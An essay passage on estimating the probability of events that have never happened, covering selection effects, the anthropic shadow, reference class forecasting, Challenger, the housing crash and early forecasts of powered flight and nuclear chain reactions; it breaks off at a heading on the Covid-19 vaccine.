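In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the standard illustration of a selection effect. An ichthyologist studies sea life by casting a net, and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures that the net cannot catch, the ichthyologist answers that anything his net can't catch isn't fish.

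Both of his conclusions are false, but the net causes only the mistake about size. Jellyfish have no gills, and if he keeps fishing he will eventually catch a large one and correct his conclusion about gills. He will never correct the one about size, however long he fishes with that net, because it can't catch the small creatures that would disprove it. In the same way, a longer record doesn't help when a selection effect hides an event.

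A forecaster can test whether a record could have shown an event by supposing that the event *did* happen and asking what the record would look like. If it would look the same as it does now, the record is not evidence that the event never happened. For example, a company with no recorded break-ins to its computers may have kept every intruder out, or it may have no way of noticing one.

Definitions can also hide events. Turbine blades in the shuttle's engines kept cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but people defending NASA's rules counted only a blade that had broken right through. "With this definition," Feynman wrote, "no engine has yet failed." About two-thirds of the blade sets that had run for more than the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power had cracks. NASA could therefore learn very little about the blades from the record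 of no failures, even though it was accurate under that definition.

### The anthropic shadow

Human extinction is the extreme case, because no species can find its own extinction in its past. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), considers events that could destroy the planet or even the observable universe. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this doesn't show that such events are rare, because anyone able to look back would find an unbroken past however common they were. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date at which the Earth formed. If planets were constantly being destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events are rare.

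In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković tried to measure how far survival distorts the record. His example was a catastrophe like the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Suppose it had a 50% chance of happening in some stretch of the past, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the catastrophe, and humans would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 would escape it. Only 50 of the 550 planets with people left to study the past, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their records. The true chance was 50%, so an estimate based on the survivors' records would be too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls to zero.

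*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect. The paper, which considered asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, concluded that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that observers could not survive. If this is right, humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence that it will continue.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate a limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is one in ten, and at 1 in 14,000 it is one in a million. They therefore concluded that the true risk is probably below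 the first figure and almost certainly below the second. The rule of three, which uses a chance of one in twenty, gives a limit of 1 in 67,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the first figure to 1 in 870,000.

They then tested how much a shadow could have distorted these figures. A species can date its own fossils only if it has language, writing and science, which take time to develop. If they take long enough, every species able to do the calculation will have a long past, even if most species go extinct early.

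In the simplest model, the ability to study the past arrives in a single chance step that is equally likely every year. However improbable that step is, the limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to only about 1 in 53,000. It rises so little because, if extinction usually comes quickly, the few species that develop science before going extinct must have developed it quickly too. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to develop. The exceptions will have developed science after about 1,000 years, so they will look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

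The reasoning fails if science takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, because only the last 5,000 years of human survival would then be evidence about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because hardly anything in biology or culture happens on a fixed timetable. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years would be less than 1 in 200 million. Anyone who believes humans were that lucky should also accept that science might, with luck, have come early. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

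Other species' histories provide a further check, because those species did not have to survive for humans to be here. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well under the limit. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If humanity had survived the Toba eruption only by luck, other great apes should show signs of a population collapse at about the same time, but most of them don't.

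The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed bias does not exist. Toby Crisford had independently reached the same view in a 2022 essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. The essay describes a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have recorded fewer catastrophes than the true rate would produce, just as survivors do. Should they raise their estimate to correct for this?

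They should not, because the blue sky is evidence that catastrophes are rare. Ćirković's figures can illustrate this for survival. We can compare a 50% chance of catastrophe with a 5% chance, keeping the 10% chance of surviving one and assuming that the survivors find no catastrophe in their past.

1. The probability of surviving with a clean record is 0.5 under the higher rate and 0.95 under the lower. The likelihood ratio is 1.9 in favour of the lower rate, which is what someone who had never heard of the shadow would calculate.
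2. Someone worried about the shadow takes survival for granted and asks how probable a clean record is *among survivors*. The answers are 0.91 and 0.99, and the ratio shrinks to 1.09.
3. But survival was also more probable under the lower rate, at 0.955 against 0.55, a ratio of 1.74.
4. Multiplying 1.09 by 1.74 gives 1.9 again.

The anthropic shadow appears only if the forecaster stops at step 2. So the dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could never have observed the alternative.

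Crisford answers with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, then has to play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time. Players who swap survive both about one time in 1,000, because they have to use the dangerous gun once. It is hard to see how a player who knows these odds could have no preference, as they should if survival is no evidence of which gun they picked.

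Defenders of the anthropic shadow have a better reply, which is that there may be so many inhabited planets that observers were bound to exist somewhere. In that case, the existence of observers is no evidence about the rate. Crisford accepts that this can work, but only if people reason as though they were drawn at random from the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. If they use a wider group, such as everyone who ever lives on any of the planets, the cancelling factor comes back. Nobody has a principled way of saying which moment on another planet is the "same point" as ours, so the argument depends on an arbitrary choice.

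The critics have the stronger case, though for natural extinction the dispute hardly affects the limit. It stays at 1 in 87,000 if there is no shadow, and a shadow would raise it by less than a factor of two unless science could not have come early. Ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem when someone picks the survivors out of a larger group. For example, an investor who studies only the funds still in business will underestimate how often funds fail.

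### Do the old conditions still hold?

Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only about eighty, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If he was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. The long record of human survival can't be used to rule out this estimate, because nuclear weapons didn't exist for almost all of it.

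The classic example of a record that does not cover the case is the Indian prince in Hume's *Of Miracles*, who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" in demanding strong testimony, but he distinguished frost from a miracle. Frost was merely not *conformable* to the prince's experience, rather than *contrary* to it, because he had never been anywhere cold. Hume adds in a note that the people of Sumatra have always seen water liquid in their own climate and would rightly be astonished if their rivers froze. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be sure what it does there.

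Laplace's rule gives the same result. A prince who had watched his local river every day for fifty years without seeing ice would have about 18,000 trials, and the rule would put the chance of ice there the next morning at about 1 in 18,000. He would have no trials for a river in a Russian January, so his probability of ice there would stay at its starting value.

Hume also saw why the Indian prince could not have predicted ice by extending a trend. Water stays liquid down to the freezing point and then turns hard, rather than thickening gradually as it cools, so the prince could not have learned about ice from cool mornings in India. A technology that works only above some threshold of power or cost can surprise people in the same way, because every attempt below the threshold fails about equally badly.

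Hume's distinction is hard to apply because every new case differs from the old ones in some respect, and the forecaster has to judge which differences matter. The prince had no reason to think temperature mattered. Forecasters who know something about the causes can check whether the next case falls outside the range of the earlier ones in any factor that affects the outcome.

Before the loss of Challenger, NASA failed to check what its flight record could have shown. With 24 safe flights and no other information, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the next one. The engineers estimated 1 in 100, and the managers 1 in 100,000. Laplace's rule would require about 100,000 safe flights to give the managers' figure, so that figure did not come from the record. The shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, with two fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space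 Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. That is a rate of one fatal accident per 68 missions. Two accidents are too few to decide between the engineers' estimate and Laplace's, but at the managers' rate, the chance of two or more in 135 flights was about one in a million.

Laplace's formula takes no account of how rockets work, yet it gave a much better estimate than the managers did. The engineers' figure came closest to the programme's eventual average, but Laplace's was closest for the early flights, which NASA later judged to have carried a risk of around 1 in 10.

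The 24 flights also produced warnings that a count of losses leaves out. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas had leaked past them or eaten into them. The worst erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials claimed this gave "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, which an engineer would call a failure of the design even though the bridge was still standing. The rings were not designed to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, so there was no reason to expect the next erosion to stop at a third.

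The conditions then changed. O-rings stiffen in the cold, and Challenger took off on a morning about 15°F colder than any previous launch. The 24 earlier safe flights had not tested the O-rings in such cold, just as Sumatra's warm rivers could not show whether water freezes. According to NASA, exhaust leaking from a booster burned through the external fuel tank 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

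NASA also planned to run the shuttle's main engines harder. Earlier flights had mostly run them at 104% of rated power, and NASA planned to use 109% to lift heavier loads. Feynman saw estimates that blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting. Hamlin later found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps instead of falling smoothly with experience, and that it could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. A safe record can encourage that choice by making the margin look unnecessary.

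American house prices before 2007 followed this pattern on a much larger scale. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then President Bush's chief economic adviser, dismissed a question about a housing crash by saying that the country had never had a nationwide fall in house prices. That was roughly true since the Second World War, but prices had fallen in the Depression. They had also fallen in single regions, including Texas in the 1980s and California in the 1990s. Because these regional falls had come at different times, investors thought they could guard against them by holding mortgages from across the country.

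But lenders had begun making far more loans to people with poor credit, often with little or no proof of income, and many of those borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing as their homes gained value. Lenders felt safe doing this partly because national prices had gone so long without falling, so their reliance on the record helped to destroy the conditions that had produced it. From 2006 to 2012, national prices fell by about a quarter.

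People who live on flood plains make a related mistake. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) cites a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found them to be "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed unable to picture a flood that had never happened, and they treated the largest one they remembered as the most they needed to worry about, when the small floods ought to have warned them that larger ones were possible. That may be why people turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised.

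Dams and levees make the record still more misleading. Later research by Burton and colleagues, which Yudkowsky also describes, found that these defences made floods rarer but apparently led people to take fewer precautions. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly damage rose. In an invented example, a town that used to lose $10 million in a flood every ten years builds a levee, fills the land behind it with houses, and then loses $200 million once a century. Its average loss doubles from $1 million to $2 million a year. Yet after fifty years without a flood, its residents could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong since the levee was built.

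A forecaster should suspect that a record has failed this third check when someone can name a cause that has changed, when the record contains unexplained near misses, or when people have begun to take larger risks because nothing has gone wrong. The forecaster should then count only the trials that resemble the next one in the ways that matter. None of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's final launch would count, because none had tested the seals in freezing weather.

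## Choosing what to compare the event with

In 2015 Greece came close to leaving the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster who described the event only as a country leaving the euro had no past cases to count. AI as Normal Technology quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that "Grexit" would also have been a forced currency conversion, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement and a failed negotiation. A forecaster could have counted the many past cases of any of these.

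Whether an event is the first of its kind depends on how narrowly we describe it. Challenger's last flight came after thousands of other rocket launches, but it was the first shuttle flight to carry a schoolteacher and the first to launch in such cold. Of those two firsts, only the cold contributed to the accident.

### The reference class problem

In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely an imaginary John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to live to sixty-one. An insurer could look up what share of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, or what share of people with consumption do, and would get very different answers. Smith belongs to both groups and to many others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called the difficulty of choosing between such groups the problem of the reference class.

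A case belongs to many classes at once, and the event has happened at different rates in those classes. The rules of probability do not determine which rate applies to the case.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. That suits insurers, who have millions of records, but two equally narrow classes can conflict. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, but Republicans usually are not. Narrowing the class to Quaker Republicans leaves few people to count, and narrowing it again to those who became president leaves only Nixon and Herbert Hoover.

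In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek splits the problem into two questions. The first is what Smith's probability of survival really is. Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to a condition, so the probability of survival given that someone is an Englishman of fifty and the probability given that he has consumption can both be correct. The second question is which of these probabilities should guide an insurer who has to charge Smith a single premium. Hájek concedes that this question remains unsolved. He also argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning, so a forecaster can't escape it by treating probabilities as degrees of belief.

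### Reference class forecasting

In many practical cases, a rough choice of class is still far better than none. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this while working with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. Everyone wrote down how long they thought the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result.

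The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky proposed a remedy in 1979, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out as a method called reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
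2. Work out the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Past rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7% more than forecast. If planners price a new railway at £1 billion, the method raises the estimate to about £1.45 billion unless they can show why theirs should overrun less. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Hardly anyone had used it before then, and Flyvbjerg and his co-workers had found no examples in the several hundred transport forecasts they reviewed.

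The second step is difficult when an event has never happened, because the outcomes in the class include no example of it. Flyvbjerg grants that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. But he thinks the method helps most with projects that are new only to the people running them, and that most new projects are like this.

Managers often see their projects as more unusual than they are, which Flyvbjerg (2021) calls uniqueness bias in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. To measure its effects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. On the fitted line,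 projects rated 1 came in about 6% under budget and those rated 10 about 38% over.

In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more for uniqueness. They found one for every project, in the same organisation or the same industry. A manager at one logistics company had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

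The link with cost is less certain than the finding about precedents. The researchers interviewed managers after the projects had ended, so some may have come to see their project as one of a kind only after its costs had overrun. The estimate of five points per step is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about one to nine, and the ratings had no significant link with delays or with the benefits delivered. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the bias causes the overruns, but a correlation like this can't establish that.

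Still, the study is a good reason to distrust "this time is different", and also "nothing like this has ever happened", which is what the Czech manager believed. Like him, people who argue from a lack of precedent usually haven't searched hard for precedents.

Data can sometimes show that one type of project really does differ from others. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT costs were riskier, mainly because of extreme overruns. A forecaster would therefore have been wrong to group IT with roads and bridges, even though managers were also wrong to think their own IT project was unlike other IT projects.

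A loosely similar class of events can still provide a bound. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had yet done as a programme. Flyvbjerg thought he could not help because he had data only on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. The official proposed using the transport figures as a floor, on the assumption that nuclear work would be riskier, and adjusting the estimate later. Forecasters can also break an event into parts that have precedents. For example, a bank's overhaul of its computer systems may be new as a whole but include steps that have been done before, such as moving data from an old system to a new one.

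### One event, four classes

There are many more classes to choose from for a whole technology than for a warehouse package. The Economist doubted that AI would cause lasting mass unemployment. The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes that people might put this event in, to estimate the chance of it happening within twenty years.

| Class | Cases | Times it happened | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
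| Goals of ambitious research fields | 8 | 3 | 40% |
| Transformative inventions | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Failed technology hype | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Predictions of doom | 100 | 0 | 1% |

The estimates differ by a factor of forty, and each count hides further choices.

The research goals class consists of eight goals that scientists and engineers were seriously pursuing in 1960. By 1980 they had landed people on the Moon, launched communications satellites and put a supersonic airliner into service. They had not achieved fusion power, a cure for cancer, control of the weather, fluent machine translation or the eradication of malaria. Replacing malaria with smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, raises the estimate to 50%. The class also helps estimate only whether researchers will build machines that can do most people's work, and mass unemployment might not follow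 even if they did.

The seven inventions come from Transformer's list of past job scares, none of which ended in lasting mass unemployment. The result depends largely on the small number of cases, because Laplace's rule can't give a probability below 11% after only seven trials.

The proper reference class for a hyped technology is all technologies that attracted a lot of hype, including those that lived up to it. Forecasters shouldn't use "failed technology hype" as the class, because including only failures assumes the answer, and the estimated chance of success falls as they add more flops to the list. Nor could anyone in 1995 have known whether the internet belonged in that class.

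Predictions of doom have a similar problem if "doom" means the end of the world, since nobody would be around to record a correct one. They are also not independent trials. A sect that announces a new date every year for a century has repeated one mistake, but a careless forecaster would count a hundred separate failures, and could extend the list to a thousand to put the chance that the next prediction is right at 0.1%.

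A person who expects no trouble can cite doomsday sects, while one who is worried can cite the Moon landing, and both can claim to be taking the outside view. Forecasters sometimes call this reference class tennis. The same problem arises in court. Officers arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian heroin smuggler, at a New York airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody caught him. Prosecutors estimated that amount from what was found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. Scholars have argued ever since about whether that was the right class, including whether it should have been limited to Nigerians and to that airport.

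### Narrowing the choice

No rule picks a single correct class, but some choices are easier to defend than others.

The best cases to compare with an event are those that share the features that cause the outcome. This is Franklin's remedy for the reference class problem. To value a house, an agent compares it with others that have the same number of bathrooms and ignores the owner's eye colour. The two standard explanations for why technology has not caused lasting mass unemployment are that technologies spread slowly and that machines leave people other valuable tasks to do. The most informative past cases would therefore be technologies that spread fast or that took over nearly everything a group of workers could do. Few inventions have done the latter to human workers, but engines did it to horses. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and only a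 few million by 1960. This is a single case, and horses could not retrain or vote, but it resembles the feared event in the most important respect, which is that machines took over nearly all the work they could do.

This method needs some causal knowledge, which forecasters may lack or may distort to get the answer they want. To guard against distortion, they can write down the class and the rule for what belongs in it before they count any outcomes. The rule should use only conditions that people could have checked at the time, such as heavy funding by at least three governments. A class of "technologies that proved important" fails this requirement because importance of that kind can be judged only afterward. It also helps if the person who picks the class doesn't know which answer it will give.

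Often several classes remain plausible, and the forecaster can average them. Suppose we drop failed hype and give 60% of the weight to inventions, 20% to research goals and 20% to predictions of doom. The average is 15%, and more than half of it comes from research goals. Cutting their weight to 5% and giving the difference to inventions lowers the average to about 10.5%. When the estimates differ this much, the most useful question is how much weight the class with the highest estimate deserves, because changing a low estimate from 1% to 0.01% hardly affects the average.

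Another approach is to count only the occasions when people had equally good reasons to expect the event. Suppose a certain kind of large change happened in two of the last hundred decades, a rate of 2%. If there was a strong, detailed case for expecting it in only five of those decades, including the two when it happened, the rate for decades with a strong case is 40%. If there was an equally strong case in fifty decades, including those two, the rate is only 4%.

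The same reasoning applies to a change that has never happened. If nobody had a good reason to expect it before, its absence in past decades is weak evidence about what will happen once somebody does. But if twenty equally convincing predictions failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of coming true. The lack of a precedent therefore matters most when many convincing predictions have failed. Judging how convincing they were is the hard part, because a failed prediction looks much weaker afterwards than it did to the informed people who believed it.

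### When no class seems to fit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, think that no reference class can justify estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: counting similar cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust a forecaster's judgment.

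Estimating a probability by counting past cases works well for coin flips and fairly well for car accidents, where choosing a different set of past data might change the estimate by 20%. It is less reliable for events like Greece leaving the euro. People have compared human extinction caused by AI with extinctions of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it.

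A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and government rather than physics. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgment, and the estimates of people who have studied the question differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

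They also argue that a good track record can't show whom to trust, because exaggerating rare risks barely changes a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Both are graded by the logarithmic score, a standard rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

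That number depends heavily on the test's set-up. If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, about 100,000 questions are enough, and if every question is about something with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. So it is possible to test people's skill with rare events, though few have tried on that scale. The test still wouldn't show that skill with ordinary rare events carries over to forecasting extinction.

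They conclude that governments that restrict what people may do, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, owe those people an explanation, and that a number with no derivation is not one. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decision-makers.

The argument is strong against anyone who offers a bare "10%" as grounds for a law, but weaker as a reason for governments to do without probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction differs from other events only in degree, and they don't establish how much difference is too much. They also say that governments rightly spend little time worrying about alien invasions. That is a judgment that the probability is very low, even though alien invasions have no reference class either.

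Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Suppose a team of experts reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, and percentages distinguish these cases better than more and more adverbs would. Giving a percentage doesn't imply having any particular amount of evidence, since 50% is the right figure both for a fair coin and for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters. When they give events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and clients who relied on some other number would do worse.

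On AI, he starts from the historical record, in which most technologies do not destroy the world. He thinks this justifies a low prior, but that the forecaster can't simply count technologies and treat AI as a typical one, because AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. He adds that someone who knew nothing about the matter should say 50%. This is the weakest part of his case, because it repeats the mistake that Keynes mocked with his example of statements in Arabic.

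Alexander shows that people can reasonably state such numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the numbers are authoritative, so both can largely be right. They disagree about whether forecasting skill transfers from one kind of question to another. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that were answered within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor would trust an election forecaster no more on AI extinction than on an alien landing.

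A middle position is that beliefs about such events should be probabilistic but imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual model, in which a set of probability functions represents one person's beliefs, like a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, the chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that a definite number could sometimes be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence.

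The committee model suits an event that has never happened. Each member starts with a different prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. After fifty years without the event, a member who began with Laplace's prior gives it a 16% chance in the next decade and one who began with Haldane's gives it 0.3%, so a forecaster should report the whole range. That range still depends on which members are chosen. If one of them starts out certain that the event is impossible, the bottom of the range will stay at zero until the event happens.

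Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that perfectly rational people would never have imprecise beliefs. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does, and the second pays $15 if it happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first is a good bet only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Someone whose probability is a range from 10% to 80% finds neither clearly worth taking, and could turn down both. A defender of imprecise beliefs can reply that anyone who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a package. That seems right, but it means people need more than the range to decide what to do.

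In practice, hardly anyone believes probabilities should be completely precise. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, which most people would find silly. He concludes that the real question is how imprecise to be. Critics answer that the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. A forecaster can also give one number and say how far it would probably move after another week's work, which conveys much of the same information as a range.

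The choice of comparison matters when the resulting estimates fall on both sides of the point where a decision would change. Suppose the estimates for mass unemployment run from 1% to 40%, and a safeguard would prevent all of the damage. If the safeguard costs 0.5% of the damage, it is worth buying at every estimate in the range, and if it costs 50%, it is worth buying at none of them. If it costs 10%, the committee members disagree, but a forecaster with a best guess of 15% would buy it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether people should sometimes suspend judgment about which of two outcomes is likelier. Someone who does that here has no best guess to base the decision on.

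## What past first occurrences of technologies show

People achieved powered flight, a nuclear chain reaction and a Covid-19 vaccine even though none of these had been done before. They have also waited generations for commercial fusion power and everyday flying cars, and still have neither. If an informed person could have told these two groups apart beforehand, the signs that person would have used might also help forecast events that have not happened yet.

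### Powered flight

In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, then one of the most famous astronomers in the United States, published a magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, doubting that people would ever fly. His readers had seen the railway, the telegraph and the telephone arrive, and many had concluded that nothing was impossible. Newcomb argued that this was bad reasoning about "a wonder long sought and never found".

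Newcomb also argued from physics. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, which favours small machines, so he expected the first success to be a watchmaker's toy that could lift an insect. He thought carrying a person would take a new metal or a new force. He argued against the flying machine again in another magazine on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Newcomb (1906) still held in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that known materials and forces could not carry people long distances through the air, although the Wrights had by then flown 24 miles without landing.

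A forecaster relying only on the record at the end of 1901 would have had to choose a start date for it. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 2% chance of success within two years if the record starts in 1799, when George Cayley designed a fixed-wing aircraft, and a 17% chance if it starts in 1891, when Otto Lilienthal began gliding. The formula gives even odds of success within 102 years with the first start date and within 10 years with the second.

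Wilbur Wright's guess fell between the two. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reproduces, he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The National Park Service's *Road to First Flight* gives the figure as a thousand years. He was discouraged at the end of a bad season when he made the prediction, but he had better information than almost anyone alive.

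The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings at dozens of angles. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had learned to their surprise that Lilienthal's lift tables were largely correct. The main error was in an eighteenth-century figure for air pressure, which was about 50% too high. Petrol engines were also getting lighter, and by 1903 the brothers could have one built that suited their machine.

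Outsiders who didn't know about the wind tunnel could still have seen other signs. Wilbur later testified that people treated flight as "the standard of impossibility", and that the great variety of animals that fly had encouraged him and Orville, according to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew a 25-pound steam-powered model for more than half a mile, so Newcomb's prediction about the insect was already wrong when he made it. A journal called *Flying* existed by January 1901, according to the University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time*.

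Newcomb's scaling law was correct, but it applies only to machines of the same design, as he acknowledged in 1906. Builders could redesign a toy aircraft as they enlarged it. After a pilot flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American wrote that his aircraft had needed no new force or material.

### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Times reported it the next day. Rutherford had good reason to say this, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing charged particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed because nuclei repel them.

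Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and saw a way round the problem. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

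Again, the estimate depends heavily on what we count. Rutherford had reported the first artificial transformation of an atom in 1919. Fourteen years without useful power from such a transformation would imply a 39% chance of a chain reaction within the next nine years, though the formula is unreliable for so short a record. A forecaster who looked at explosives would have been much more sceptical. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A thousand years without such a jump would imply about a 1% chance of one by 1945.

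The new factor was the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. But an informed person in 1933 could have known only that atoms held enormous energy and that neutrons might release it. Nobody knew of an element that would emit more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard tested the wrong ones, and by late 1938 he was ready to give up his patent. Then chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and by the spring of 1939 several teams had shown that each split released more than one neutron. Anyone following the physics should have given a chain reaction a low probability in 1933 and a high one by 1939.

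Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he wrongly assumed they were the only possible ones, even though his own laboratory had discovered the neutron a year earlier.

### The Covid-19 vaccine

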